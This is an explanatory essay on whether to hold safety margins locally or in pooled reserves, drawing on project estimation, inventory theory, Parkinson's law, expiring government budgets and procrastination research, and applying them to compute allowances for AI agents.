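# Local safety margins versus pooled reserves in projects, inventories and AI compute budgets

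## What a safety margin is and where it can be held

A safety margin is time, stock, money or computing capacity that someone holds beyond what they expect to need. A builder who expects a job to take five days and promises it in eight has a margin of three days. A shop that expects to sell 100 pairs of boots before the next delivery and stocks 130 has a margin of 30 pairs. These margins protect against bad luck, but they make the builder's customer wait longer and tie up the shop's money in stock.

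An organization with many such jobs has to decide where to keep that protection. Each person or unit can hold its own, or the organization can keep one central reserve for whoever needs it. Project managers and inventory theorists have argued about this choice for decades. Organizations that run many AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks) now face it too, because each agent needs an allowance of computing time or money and nobody knows beforehand how much it will use.

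### A single estimate hides a distribution

A driver who is asked how long the trip to work takes will probably give one number. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) presents an illustrative record of 1,000 such trips. The most common time is 30 minutes, but only about 30% of the trips take 30 minutes or less. The median, with half the trips on either side of it, is about 37 minutes, and the mean is about 40. A driver has to allow 55 minutes to be on time nine days in ten, and 70 minutes to be on time 99 days in 100.

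These figures are percentile estimates. A P50 estimate has a 50% chance of being enough, and a P90 estimate has a 90% chance. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Guidance Note 3B* requires both from public bodies that seek federal money for a project, so that officials can see how much of the request is safety margin.

Most estimates come without any such label. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report that when software developers estimated a programming task and then had to explain what their number meant, 37% said it was the time the work would take if nothing went wrong, and 27% said it was the most likely time. Only 9% had given a figure they thought very likely to be enough, 5% meant the median, and 22% did not know. A manager who assumes that everybody pads and cuts all these estimates by a fifth removes a margin from a few developers and necessary working time from many of the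 others.

The problem gets worse when someone adds the estimates up. In its guidance *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods*, the US Government Accountability Office lists a minimum, a most likely and a maximum cost for each of seven elements of a programme to buy 32 unmanned aircraft. The most likely costs sum to $2.47 billion. When analysts simulate the programme thousands of times, drawing each element's cost from its range, the total stays within $2.47 billion in only about 15% of the runs. It stays within $2.61 billion in 50% of the runs and within $2.79 billion in 80%. The Australian Department of Finance's *Defining P50 and P80* has a similar example, in which a base estimate built from most likely values also has roughly a 15% chance of not being exceeded.

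A manager who budgets at the 80% level in the American case asks for $320 million more than the first estimate. If each range has the triangular shape that such simulations typically use, the mean cost of the aircraft is about $2.63 billion. Half of the extra money therefore brings the budget up to the mean, and the other $160 million or so is margin.

### Why the long tail is on the right

In that programme, the software for one aircraft might cost $3 million less than its most likely figure or $17 million more. Most durations and costs are lopsided in this way, and statisticians call the longer, upper side a right tail. A task can't take less than zero time, but there is almost no limit to how long it can take. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen mention a poet who spent six years on five lines. A delay also makes further delay more likely, because it leaves more time for things to go wrong.

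Tasks will overrun on average even when the estimator has no bias towards optimism. Bernhardsson (2019), in *Why software projects take longer than you think*, supposes that a task estimated at one week is equally likely to take half a week, one week or two weeks. The estimate matches the median, but the mean is 1.17 weeks, so a plan made of many such tasks will take about a sixth longer than estimated.

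Real projects can be far more lopsided than that. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, compared actual with estimated cost for 4,677 IT projects. The median ratio was 1.0, with overruns and underruns about equally common, but the mean was 1.8. The largest was 280, for a small piece of workflow software budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000. The curve that best fits their data has a tail so heavy that its variance is undefined, so a standard deviation from past projects is a poor guide to the next one. They suggest that a fault in one component sets off repairs in others that depend on it. Their simulation of this mechanism produces such a tail, which shows only that the explanation is possible. The sample probably understates the problem, because only 29 of the 367 firms they approached supplied data and cancelled projects are missing.

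The cost of running an AI agent also has a right tail. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 software problems and counted tokens, the small pieces of text that providers use to measure and bill a model's work. On the same problem, the most expensive run typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. When asked to predict their own token use, all the models underestimated it.

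People and AI models both judge the width of the distribution poorly. Jørgensen, in *The Ignorance of Confidence Levels in Minimum-Maximum Software Development Effort Intervals*, reports that ranges which software professionals call 90% certain typically contain the actual effort only 60–70% of the time. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, found that AI agents did worse. The agents' own 90% ranges for token use, given before a run began, contained the outcome 52.7% of the time, compared with 82.0% for a statistical forecaster trained on earlier runs. A margin that a unit sets by its own judgement may therefore be much thinner than the unit believes.

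### Local margins, pooled reserves and buffers

In a kitchen renovation, an electrician, a plumber, a plasterer and a cabinet fitter might work one after another, each expecting to need five days but asking for eight. The plan then takes 32 days, 12 of which are margin. Each trade's three extra days are a *local margin*, or padding, which is an amount that one task or unit holds above its expected need.

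The homeowner could instead schedule 20 days of work and keep eight spare days at the end for whichever trade runs over. Those eight days are a *pooled reserve*, a margin shared by many tasks that its holder releases to whichever task needs it. They are also a *buffer*, a margin that a planner places at a chosen point to absorb variation. Some buffers protect against only one task running late, such as a spare day between the plumber and the plasterer in case the plumber runs over.

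*On the merits and pitfalls of critical chain scheduling* (Herroelen and Leus, 2000) describes a method in which planners replace the usual task estimates, which have an 80–90% chance of being met, with estimates that have a 50% chance, and move the safety to a shared buffer at the end of the project. The 50% estimate is the median, which is below the mean when a task's possible durations are skewed towards long overruns, so part of the buffer covers time that the planner should expect to need anyway.

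Firms face the same choice with inventory. *Safety Stock*, from the supply-chain trade association ASCM, cites the standard definition: stock that a firm carries against forecast errors and swings in demand or supply. A chain of ten shops can keep this stock in each shop or in one depot. In *Inventory Pooling under Heavy-Tailed Demand*, Bimpikis and Markakis distinguish local holding, where stock reserved for one location cannot serve another even when the other needs it, from full pooling, where every location draws on the same stock.

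How much to hold depends on the *service level*, the probability that the amount held covers the need. If demand follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), a planner calculates the safety stock by multiplying the standard deviation of demand by a safety factor. NC State University's *Safety Stock* lists the usual factors as 1.29 for a 90% service level, 1.65 for 95% and 2.33 for 99%. Raising the service level from 95% to 99% therefore takes about 40% more safety stock.

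Inventory managers also use "service level" for the share of demand that stock covers, and the two measures can differ widely. The *Note on Inventory Service Levels*, an MIT teaching note, gives the example of a warehouse that orders 100 units at a time. Demand while it waits for delivery has a standard deviation of 50 units, so a safety factor of 1.64 gives it a margin of 82 units. The warehouse runs out in 5% of order cycles, but it misses only about 1% of demand because most shortages are small. For a project deadline, or a computation that fails when its allowance runs out, the probability of running out usually matters more.

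### What is held, what is consumed and what lies idle

A unit *holds* everything it has reserved and *consumes* the part it uses. The rest is *idle*, and nobody else can use it unless the unit gives it back in time.

Computing clusters record all of this, so the difference is easy to see there. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) reports on ten days of monitoring 319 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, at a university in autumn 2024. Half of the jobs requesting a single GPU waited nearly two hours or longer, and the median wait for several GPUs was two days, while the cluster used 29% of its GPU computing capacity. Only about a fifth of jobs ran for within a factor of two of the time requested. Many requests were far too long, yet a third of jobs ran until their time limit cut them off, some by design. Evidently, some users of a cluster can have too much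 margin while others have too little.

Eich, Erdmann and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling users to work sustainably on shared institute computing resources*, note that a job may fail if it exceeds its memory request, so users of their physics cluster "routinely add large safety margins". Fewer than half of the jobs used even 50% of what they had requested. *DeepShare* (2026) describes a cluster where groups hold the margins instead, with 219 GPUs divided among 12 groups by fixed monthly quotas. A burst of work would exhaust one group's quota and leave its next jobs in a queue while GPUs stood unused. Average utilisation over the week was 19.8%.

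A margin against rare trouble should be idle most of the time, so idle capacity does not prove that the margin was too large. Better forecasting can still shrink it. *Autopilot* (2020) reports that at Google, the gap between a job's limit and its actual use was 46% when people set the limits and 23% when software set them from past runs. The software also cut the number of jobs severely affected by memory shortages by a factor of ten. The smaller gap came from better estimates of what jobs needed, with no change in who held the margin.

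The amount of a margin that gets used is an equally unreliable guide to the amount that was needed. Parkinson's law holds that work expands to fill the time available for its completion. The student syndrome is the habit of starting a task so late that its margin is gone before the work begins. In either case, the margin is recorded as fully used, although little or none of it absorbed bad luck. How often this happens is an empirical question, and the more often it does, the less a manager can learn from last year's spending.

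### Ten AI units

In a simple example, an organization has ten *AI units*, each an agent or group of agents with its own task and compute allowance. Each unit needs an average of 100 compute-hours (hours on one chip) a month, with a standard deviation of 20. The units' needs are normally distributed and independent of one another.

Suppose every unit needs a 95% service level and must provide it alone. Multiplying the safety factor of 1.645 by the standard deviation of 20 hours gives a margin of 32.9 hours, so each unit holds about 133 hours against an expected need of 100. The ten local margins total 329 hours.

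The units use little of this margin. In half of all months, a unit needs less than 100 hours and uses none of its margin. On average, it uses about 7.6 of its 33 extra hours a month and leaves 25 idle. Across the organization, the units use roughly 76 hours of margin a month and leave 253 idle, in addition to any of their basic 100 hours each that they leave unused in quiet months.

Each unit also has a 95% chance of getting through a month only when considered alone. The chance that all ten do is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.60, so at least one unit runs short in about 40% of months. Cutting that to 5% with local margins alone would require each unit to hold about 51 extra hours, 514 in all. Yet the chance that the ten units together need more than the 1,329 hours they hold is less than one in a million, so when one unit runs short, the others almost always have enough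 unused hours to cover it.

Real agents' consumption has a heavier right tail than a normal distribution, and units that run on the same model or share a tool may all have high consumption in the same month.

Let *total accumulation* mean everything that an organization holds above expected need, in local margins and central reserves together. In the example, it is 329 hours with local margins only. One shared reserve would need about 104 hours for a 95% chance of covering all ten units. If the units gave up their own margins, total accumulation would fall by about two thirds, but if they kept them, it would rise to about 433 hours. Statistics alone cannot settle whether moving the margin to the centre lowers the total or only changes who holds it. That also depends on what the units ask for once they know the reserve exists, and on what its controller, who may be an AI, does with it.

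## How spare time and money get used up: Parkinson's law

A plumber who asks for eight days in case a pipe bursts, but needs only five, may still take eight. If this is common, an organization can save time by removing margins from individual tasks, even without any gain from pooling them. If it is rare, most margins protect against real delays, and removing them without a replacement will make more work late.

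### What Parkinson wrote

The idea takes its name from *Parkinson's Law*, a satirical essay by the historian C. Northcote Parkinson that first appeared in *The Economist* in 1955. It opens with the "commonplace observation" that work expands to fill the time available for its completion. Parkinson's example is an elderly lady who spends a whole day sending a postcard to her niece, a task that would take a busy man three minutes. She spends an hour finding the card, another finding her spectacles, and 20 minutes deciding whether to carry an umbrella to the postbox.

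The rest of the essay is about the growth of government staff. In Parkinson's account, an overworked official asks for two subordinates rather than share the work with a colleague, who would become a rival for promotion. Each subordinate later gets two assistants for the same reason. Seven people now do what one did before, and all are busy because they spend their days redrafting one another's papers. The "law" Parkinson announces is that the number of officials grows at a steady rate whatever the amount of work.

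Parkinson's main evidence comes from the British navy. Between 1914 and 1928, the navy went from 62 capital ships in commission to 20 and from 146,000 officers and men to 100,000, while the number of Admiralty officials rose from 2,000 to 3,569. The Colonial Office grew from 372 officials in 1935 to 1,661 in 1954, while the empire was in decline. He ends with a mock formula that always puts staff growth between 5.17% and 6.56% a year, regardless of "the amount of work (if any) to be done".

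These figures show that a bureaucracy can grow while the thing it administers shrinks, but not that the officials had less to do. Nobody measured their work, and a smaller navy with new aircraft and submarines could have needed more paperwork. The figures also don't measure how long anyone took over a task, so evidence for Parkinson's opening sentence must come from elsewhere.

### Experiments with spare time

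Some of the evidence for Parkinson's law comes from the social psychologist Elliot Aronson, who became interested in it after taking three weeks to write a lecture that he could have written in three hours. Aronson and Gerard published an experiment on excess time in 1966. As *Time* magazine described Aronson's test, student volunteers had to prepare a talk about smoking, and one group had five minutes while another had 15. Both groups then received a similar task and could take as long as they liked. The first group again finished in about five minutes, but the second took eight minutes on average, or 60% longer. *Time* reports that follow-up experiments by Aronson and several colleagues, including David Landy, had the same result.

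This matters to anyone who plans from past records, because a generous allowance on one job may slow down the next. The effect was partial, however. The second group had originally received ten more minutes than the first but used only three more once it could choose. The students may also have had a good reason to take longer. Someone given 15 minutes to prepare a talk can reasonably conclude that the experimenter wants a fuller one, and may then try to meet the same standard the second time.

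Brannon, Hershberger and Brock (1999), in *Timeless Demonstrations of Parkinson's First Law*, judged that all earlier demonstrations of the law in individuals had design flaws that might have produced the result. They asked undergraduates to judge photographs of faces and led them to expect four sets. Before the third set, they told some of the students that the fourth was cancelled. These students took longer over the third set than students who still expected a fourth. The effect appeared again in two exact replications and in a fourth study, in which participants worked through negatively toned phrases using an objective criterion instead of a subjective one.

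This is better evidence than the talks about smoking because the cancellation freed up time without suggesting that the third set deserved more of it. We still don't know which group changed its pace. Students with another set ahead of them may have hurried, while the others worked at a comfortable speed. All four studies also come from one team, and students working through photographs have much less at stake than engineers with a delivery date.

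A longer deadline can also make a task seem harder. Zhu, Bagchi and Hock (2019), in *Mere Deadline Effect*, found that people make this inference even when the length of the deadline has nothing to do with the difficulty. Their three experiments used tasks such as planning for retirement and organizing a party. According to Medical Xpress (2018), people who make this inference expect to need more time and money, and may therefore put the task off or abandon it. If that is right, a manager who adds a margin to a deadline may also raise the worker's estimate of the time and money the job requires.

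More time doesn't always mean slower work. In *Procrastination and the Non-Monotonic Effect of Deadlines on Task Completion*, Knowles, Servátka and colleagues (2021) invited people to fill in an online survey that would earn a donation for charity, and gave them a week, a month or no deadline. The fewest people responded with a month's deadline, and the most with no deadline. The researchers suggest that people took the month-long deadline as permission to procrastinate.

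### Why an eight-day allowance produces an eight-day job

Suppose a worker has eight days for a report that should take five, and hands it in on the eighth day. She may have worked more slowly and taken longer breaks. If so, she would have finished the same report three days sooner with a five-day deadline. Or she may have had a usable draft on the fifth day and spent the other three polishing it. Then the shorter deadline would have made the report somewhat worse, and whether that matters depends on what the report is for.

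Bryan and Locke (1967) prefer a third explanation, that people take their goal from the time available and adjust their pace to meet it. If they are right, her manager could keep the eight days as protection and still speed up the work by giving her a target of five.

She may instead have finished on the fifth day and told nobody, because an early finish would bring her more work or a tighter deadline next time. This is *hidden earliness*, in which the owner of a finished task hands it over only on the planned date. She needs a reason to report early, and asking her to work faster would achieve nothing because she already did.

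The project's records look the same in all four cases, but the experiments help to separate some of them. When Aronson's students began their second task, both groups were equally free to be lazy, so a simple drop in effort can't explain why one group took longer. The students must have carried over a goal, or a standard for what a finished talk looks like. Goals taken from a deadline explain the photograph studies less well, because those students slowed down when the remaining work shrank, though their deadline hadn't been extended. Reduced effort or extra care fits better. None of these experiments gave people an obvious reason to hide that they had finished, so we can learn little from them about concealment, which could easily be the most important of the four in a firm where early finishers get more work.

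Extra time may not lead to better work. Frank Andrews of the University of Michigan studied scientists and engineers and found that those who felt more time pressure scored above average on usefulness, innovation and productivity over the following five years, even after he controlled for education, seniority and supervisory status. Good performance did not predict later time pressure well, so he suggests that the pressure may have helped to cause the performance. However, people who felt under pressure may also have had more interesting projects or cared more about them, and a manager could not reproduce either by shortening a deadline.

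*Parkinson's Law Revisited*, a chapter of the software-management book *Peopleware*, describes managers who are convinced that the only way to get work done is to set an impossibly optimistic delivery date. Parkinson's law does not justify this when the estimate contains no margin, as with the many software estimates that assume nothing will go wrong.

### Budgets that expire

The best data on spare resources concern money. Most US federal agencies must commit their discretionary budgets by 30 September, the end of the fiscal year, or return what is left to the Treasury. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2013) models what an agency does under this rule. The *American Economic Review* published a revised version in 2017.

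In their model, an agency doesn't know how useful spending will be later in the year, and each extra dollar it spends in a given period buys less than the one before. It therefore holds some money back in case something important comes up. At the end of the year, unspent money is worth nothing to the agency, so it spends whatever is left, even on projects worth less than they cost the public.

Suppose an agency has $12 million for the year, and each half-year is equally likely to be quiet or busy. In a quiet half, only the first $3 million of spending is worth its cost, while in a busy half the first $9 million is. If the value of spending rises with the logarithm of the amount, the agency does best to spend $4 million in a quiet first half and $7.2 million in a busy one. It therefore spends an average of $5.6 million in the first half and has an average of $6.4 million left for the second.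 If both halves turn out to be quiet, it spends $8 million in the second half, when only the first $3 million is worth its cost.

The money the agency holds back is a sensible local margin. The waste occurs because the money expires. Officials have a further reason to spend it if they expect Congress to treat leftover money as a sign that the agency needs less next year.

The spending records closely match the first prediction. Liebman and Mahoney analysed 14.6 million federal contract awards from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. Agencies committed 8.7% of the money in the last week of the fiscal year, 4.9 times the average for other weeks. A former procurement officer on the West Coast told them that he got a call at 9 p.m. every 30 September, when the fiscal year had just ended in the east, asking whether he could use some money in his remaining three hours. Consistent with his account,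 spending on contracts under $100,000 in the Pacific time zone rose by 75% on the last day of the year.

The surge was large for construction, office furniture and information technology, where agencies can choose when to buy. It hardly existed for fuel, because the law forbids agencies from buying next year's supply with this year's money. It was also small for weapons systems, for which Congress often allows longer spending periods. One would expect this pattern if the deadline causes the rush.

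The rush continues today, and the sums are larger. Federal contract spending was $538 billion in 2009, and a Bloomberg Government analysis quoted in Political Wire's *Federal Contract Spending Set to Hit Record* (2026) projects more than $1 trillion for fiscal 2026. Between late July and the end of September, the Pentagon committed an estimated $60 billion from a special 2025 budget bill, according to Roll Call's *DOD spent record fiscal 2026 funds at breakneck pace in final weeks* (2026). It had an incentive to hurry because any of this money still unspent when the new fiscal year began faced a cut of 8.3%, *Media Monitor* (2026) reports.

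### Whether the late money is wasted

A spending surge in September could be harmless if agencies plan for it, so Liebman and Mahoney looked at ratings of 686 large federal IT projects worth $130 billion. In the published article, as reported in the American Economic Association's *Use it or lose it* (2017), 26% of projects that began in the last week of the fiscal year received one of the two lowest scores, compared with 3% of the others.

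A few very large projects account for much of the gap. In the working paper, 49% of the dollars from the last week of the year went to projects with low ratings, compared with 9% of the dollars from the rest of the year. When the authors counted each project equally, the shares were 10.6% and 5.7%. The difference was about as large among projects from the same office, so it did not seem to come from bad contracting offices that always leave things late.

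The overall rating combines a cost score, a schedule score and an assessment by the agency's chief information officer. Only the officer's assessment was lower for late projects. Liebman and Mahoney trust it more than the other two because agencies can reset a project's milestones after missing them, which inflates the cost and schedule scores.

Later data suggest the opposite. Fichtner and Albanese (2018), in *Year-End Federal Spending and Government Waste*, examined 208 federal IT projects from fiscal years 2014 to 2017. The 57 that began in the last month of a fiscal year had slightly better ratings from chief information officers, averaging 4.11 out of 5 against 3.90 for the rest. Their study is smaller than Liebman and Mahoney's and doesn't control for project type or agency. It also covers the last month of the year, while the main results of the earlier study concern the last week.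 The longer window is unlikely to explain the disagreement by itself, since Liebman and Mahoney also found lower ratings over the last month.

Fichtner and Albanese doubt the ratings, citing a government audit which found that chief information officers had underestimated the risk in 19 of 25 IT programmes. Neither study found that late projects had clearly worse results on the more objective measures, cost and schedule. The evidence for a rush to spend is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it causes waste.

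There is more direct evidence that the hurry itself does some harm. Liebman and Mahoney estimate that when agencies put contracts out to competition in the last week of the year, the chance of receiving only one bid rose by 1.7 percentage points, from a base of 20%. A few more weeks would have given some agencies a second offer to compare with the first.

### Letting agencies keep what they save

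The expiry rule is meant to send local margins back to the centre by returning whatever an agency doesn't need to the Treasury, which can use it elsewhere. But the agency decides how much it needs and gains nothing by returning money, so it has an incentive to spend what is left before it expires. Any central reserve that reclaims unused allowances on a fixed date will create the same incentive.

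One alternative is to let the agency keep its savings. Since 1992, the US Department of Justice has been allowed to move unspent money, up to 4% of its annual revenue, into a fund it can spend on IT and similar projects for up to five years. The department committed only 3.4% of its IT spending in the last week of the year, compared with 12.1% at other agencies. For its other spending, where unspent money expired, the last-week share was 9.3%, slightly above the 8.5% elsewhere.

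This is good evidence that carry-over reduces the rush, although it comes from a single department. The evidence on quality is much weaker. The department's highest-rated IT project began in the last week, but it was the only one of the 15 rated projects that did.

Liebman and Mahoney also estimate from their model that if agencies across the government could carry over unspent money, Congress could cut their budgets by 13% and get the same value from their spending. An organization might therefore reduce the total it sets aside while leaving every margin with the unit that holds it. They fitted this simplified model to the September surge and the disputed quality ratings, so the true gain could be much smaller.

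Limited carry-over does nearly as well as full carry-over because most of the benefit comes from avoiding the worst purchases. In simulations for the published version, Liebman and Mahoney (2017) found that one extra month to spend leftover money achieved 41% of the full gain, and four extra months achieved 90%. The agency can spend the old money gradually during this grace period because it also has its new budget, so the rush isn't simply postponed. In the model, letting agencies keep half of their savings is less attractive than letting them keep everything, because they would still fund some poor projects rather than lose the other half.

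Carry-over also has drawbacks. Chicago Booth Review (2013) notes that it gives Congress less control over spending and may let officials delay decisions that a deadline would have forced. Unspent money can also accumulate. The Department of Justice carried over $1.8 billion between 1994 and 2006, and Senator Tom Coburn complained in 2008 that it should have returned its unspent money to taxpayers.

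Complaints like this can undo the arrangement. If an agency expects Congress to subtract each dollar it saves from its next budget, it has no reason to save, and the model predicts that it will spend everything by the end of September, as it did before. But the simulations still produce more than half of the full gain when agencies believe they have only a 25% chance of keeping their savings.

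## Late starts and the student syndrome

A task can lose its safety margin when the work expands after it starts, but also when people put off starting. This delay, called the student syndrome, uses up the margin before any work is done.

### A remark in a novel

The management writer Eliyahu Goldratt (1997) introduced the idea in *Critical Chain*, a novel about a professor who teaches project management to working executives. In one scene, the class tries to explain why project steps finish late even though their estimates contain so much spare time. One student points to the class's own homework. They had all protested that two weeks was too short and won an extension, but probably none of them had started right away. Another student calls this "the students' syndrome", and the professor agrees from personal experience.

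Someone objects that the most overworked department in his company also finishes late, even though its people don't waste time. The professor blames multitasking. If a person has three ten-day jobs and switches between them every five days, each job takes 20 days from start to finish.

The student syndrome began as an observation without supporting data. Joel on Software (2002), a programming blog, adds an anecdote about a course whose teachers gave students one week for a hard problem set. Some of the students worked through the last two nights. The next term the teachers allowed two weeks, and the students spent the first week on other classes, sport and friends.

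### Why people put off work they mean to do

Economists usually explain such delays by present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later*, give the example of an unpleasant job that takes seven hours on 1 April or eight hours on 15 April. In February, virtually everyone would choose 1 April. When that day comes, most people would rather wait until 15 April, although the hours are the same.

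In the model, a person counts today's costs in full and multiplies all future costs by a factor *b*, which is below 1. Suppose a task costs her *c* in effort today and *c*(1 + *g*) tomorrow, where *g* is the daily growth in the cost. Its reward comes later and is the same either way. She compares *c* with *b* × *c*(1 + *g*), and puts the task off if the second is smaller, which happens whenever

*g* < 1/*b* − 1.

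At *b* = 0.8, the right-hand side is 0.25, so she waits until the cost is growing by more than 25% a day. If the task costs 100 today and the cost grows by 20% a day, doing it tomorrow feels like a cost of 96, so she plans to do it then. The next day, doing it costs 120 and waiting another day feels like 115, so she puts it off again. After five days the task costs 249. She would not have agreed on the first day to wait that long, because 249 would have felt like 199, compared with 100 for doing the task immediately.

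This person is naive in that she believes each new plan. O'Donoghue and Rabin use an example to show how much foresight helps. Someone must give up one of four Saturday films to write a report. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13, and *b* is one half. Someone without present bias writes the report on the first Saturday. A naive person puts it off every week and misses the best film. A person who can predict her own behaviour sees the first film but writes the report on the second Saturday, because she knows she would otherwise miss the last one.

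The value of 0.8 is plausible for work. *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, which combines 86 studies, estimates *b* at 0.938 for money and 0.750 for other rewards. Present bias for real effort is stronger than for money but weaker than for consumption. But the threshold is sensitive to *b*, rising from about 7% a day at 0.938 to 33% at 0.750.

### What a late start does to the odds

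Suppose a task has a median duration of 10 days and a 90% chance of taking no more than 20, and the planner allows 20. If the worker starts on day 10 instead of at once, she has ten days left, which is the median, so her chance of finishing on time falls from 90% to 50%. She has used up her margin before any trouble has appeared, and would need until day 30 to have a 90% chance again. If the duration follows a lognormal curve, a common shape with a long right tail, even starting on day 5 cuts her chance to about 77%.

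The worker's manager may notice that half of such tasks overrun, decide that 20 days is too few and allow 25. If the worker still starts ten days before the deadline, her chance of finishing on time stays at 50%, and the schedule is five days longer.

### Rushes before deadlines

König and Kleinmann (2005) followed fewer than 30 students for 21 days as they prepared for exams. They found a "deadline rush" shaped like a hyperbola, a curve that stays low for most of the period and then climbs steeply. Durakiewicz (2016), in *A universal law of procrastination*, found the same shape among working researchers submitting proposals to the US National Science Foundation, where he was a programme director. He analysed ten annual submission windows, each longer than 60 days and with more than 1,000 people submitting.

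Durakiewicz assumes that the pressure to finish is inversely proportional to the time remaining. For a 60-day window, his formula predicts that about 11% of proposals will have arrived with a week left, and that half will arrive on the last day. He reports that the formula fits the real submissions quite well without adjusting any parameters to the data.

His assumption also suggests why extra time may not lead to an earlier start. Pressure that follows this rule rises by 11% between the tenth and the ninth day before a deadline, and its daily growth reaches 25% only when five days are left. If the burden of doing the task rose in step with the pressure, a naive person with *b* = 0.8 would start about five days before the deadline, whether she had been given ten days or 50. The real burden need not follow pressure so closely, but the students with the extra week behaved this way.

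Still, a proposal's submission date is poor evidence of when the work started. A team may work steadily for two months and submit on the last day because it gains nothing by submitting early. University offices that handle the paperwork also cause delays, which Durakiewicz's model leaves out.

In *Temporal discounting predicts procrastination in the real world*, Zhang and Ma (2024) recorded when students in a psychology course did the seven hours of research participation required during a 109-day semester. Of the 84 students in the main analysis, some finished early, while others did almost everything in the last two weeks. On average, they were halfway through by about day 50, slightly ahead of an even pace. The study may understate delay, because the instructor wanted the first session done within two weeks and the analysis left out students who never completed the seven hours. Even so,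 Goldratt's characters seem to have been wrong to call last-minute starts "human nature", since many people don't start late.

Zhang and Ma also tested the economists' explanation. Students who more strongly preferred a small payment now to a larger one later tended to do their hours later in the semester. The correlation was 0.28, so this preference accounted for about 8% of the variation between students. Three earlier studies had mostly found no such link, possibly because they measured how people discount rewards. *A neuro-computational account of procrastination behavior* reports that delay was associated with steep discounting of effort, but not of rewards, both when people chose between now and tomorrow and when they had to send in completed forms from home. This fits the model, in which people put off work because effort seems less burdensome tomorrow than today.

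Patent applications provide evidence from commercial work. *Deadlines, Workflows, Task Sorting, and Work Quality* finds that filings cluster at month-end, and that the applications filed then are more complex and of lower quality. The researchers also drew on working documents from intellectual property firms, surveys of inventors and interviews with patent attorneys, according to Drexel LeBow's *How deadlines affect overall work quality*. The findings suggest that finishing under time pressure harms the work. But they don't establish that attorneys started late, since attorneys may have spent the earlier part of the month on simpler applications.

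The studies of proposals and patents show only when professionals submit their work. The evidence on how people use the time before a deadline comes from students, so a manager can't use it to estimate how often engineers or builders waste a safety margin by starting late.

### Good reasons to start late

People can gain by waiting to start a task when the work is harder at some times than at others, as Bisin and Hyndman (2019) note in *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*. A student with an exam tomorrow should start her essay the day after the exam. In their model, someone without present bias never chooses a binding early deadline, because it only takes away options.

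Herroelen and Leus explain that starting project tasks later leaves less work unfinished at any one time, reduces the chance of rework if someone discovers a design problem, and can postpone spending. Critical chain scheduling, the method promoted in Goldratt's novel, schedules many tasks to start as late as is safe, although its advocates also remove task due dates, which they blame for the student syndrome.

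Suppose that in the 20-day task there is a 30% chance that the customer will change the specification on day 5, making all earlier work useless. With the same lognormal curve, a worker has about an 86% chance of finishing on time if she starts at once and 77% if she waits for the final specification. Waiting avoids about a day and a half of wasted work on average. If she has other urgent work and a short delay would do little harm, she should probably wait. If the delivery date is critical, she should start at once, even though she may have to start over.

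A schedule shows the same five empty days whether or not the worker had a good reason to start late. Asking her in advance when she intends to start can help distinguish the two cases. Someone who is waiting for a specification will say so and start when she said she would, while a naive procrastinator will promise to start on Monday and then not do it. The reason for the delay also affects what the organization has lost, because days spent on more urgent work still produced something, even though this task no longer has its margin.

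### Whether interim deadlines help

Teachers try to prevent late starts by setting intermediate assignments and midterm exams. An article on Kim van Oorschot's research (BI Norwegian Business School, 2019) describes this remedy and calls the student syndrome common in project teams too. Splitting a long task into stages with their own due dates seems an obvious solution.

The best-known evidence for the student syndrome is an experiment by Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002). They paid 60 people to proofread three texts within three weeks, at ten cents for each error found, minus a dollar for each day late. One group had evenly spaced deadlines, another chose its own, and a third had only the final deadline. The group with evenly spaced deadlines performed best, and the group with only a final deadline performed worst.

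This result did not replicate. *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* (2024) reports a preregistered repeat of the experiment with 120 participants, 40 in each group, and twice the original payments and penalties. The deadlines had no detectable effect on errors found, days late or earnings. *Psychological Science*, which published the original experiment, published the replication in 2026.

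The replication differed from the original in some ways. Participants worked on a computer, and 51 of them never submitted the first text, while all 60 people in the original submitted all three. But odd features of the original data make it harder to attribute the failure to replicate to such differences. One would expect people who find many errors in one text to find many in the next. In the replication they did, with correlations above 0.8, but in the original data the correlations were weak and sometimes negative. Participants in the replication also rounded the times they reported, with 145 of 162 ending in a 0 or a 5, compared with 38 of 180 in the original.

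Bisin and Hyndman found that interim deadlines may even do harm. They gave 197 students two weeks to put three long lists of words into alphabetical order, for $15 a list. Students with only a final deadline completed 47.0% of the tasks. Those with evenly spaced deadlines completed 40.6%, and those who could set their own completed 36.8%. Only the difference between 47.0% and 36.8% was statistically significant. This study and the replication share at least one author, but Burger, Charness and Lynham (2011) also found that people with intermediate targets did worse than those without.

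In Bisin and Hyndman's experiment, between a third and 62% of the students who could set a binding deadline for the first task did so, depending on the session. Many then began shortly before the deadline, made mistakes and ran out of time. Students who gave up on one task rarely attempted the next.

These deadlines were strict, so a student who missed one could not hand the task in late. In Ariely and Wertenbroch's study and the replication, late work incurred only a small penalty. With a single final deadline, a student who struggled with the first list could use time she had intended for the other two. Strict interim deadlines split this shared time into a separate allowance for each list, so a student who started late could run out of time for the first list with most of the two weeks left.

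## Why delays pass along a project and early finishes do not

Suppose that in the kitchen renovation, the electrician finishes two days early, but the plumber still comes on his planned date and takes two days longer than planned. The plasterer then starts two days late, but could have started on schedule if the plumber had come two days early. A project can therefore finish late even if its tasks take as long as planned on average and nobody works slowly or puts off starting.

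### Hidden earliness

Let *q* be the planned duration of a task and *Y* the time the work really takes. If the worker hands over early work only when the planned time is up, the project's records will show a duration of

*X* = max(*q*, *Y*).

When a task scheduled for ten days takes seven, people report ten, but when it takes 13, they report 13. Baker and Trietsch (2010), in *Research Notes for Appendix A*, call the resulting spread of reported durations the Parkinson distribution. It depends only on people hiding early finishes, although its name suggests that work expands to fill the time available.

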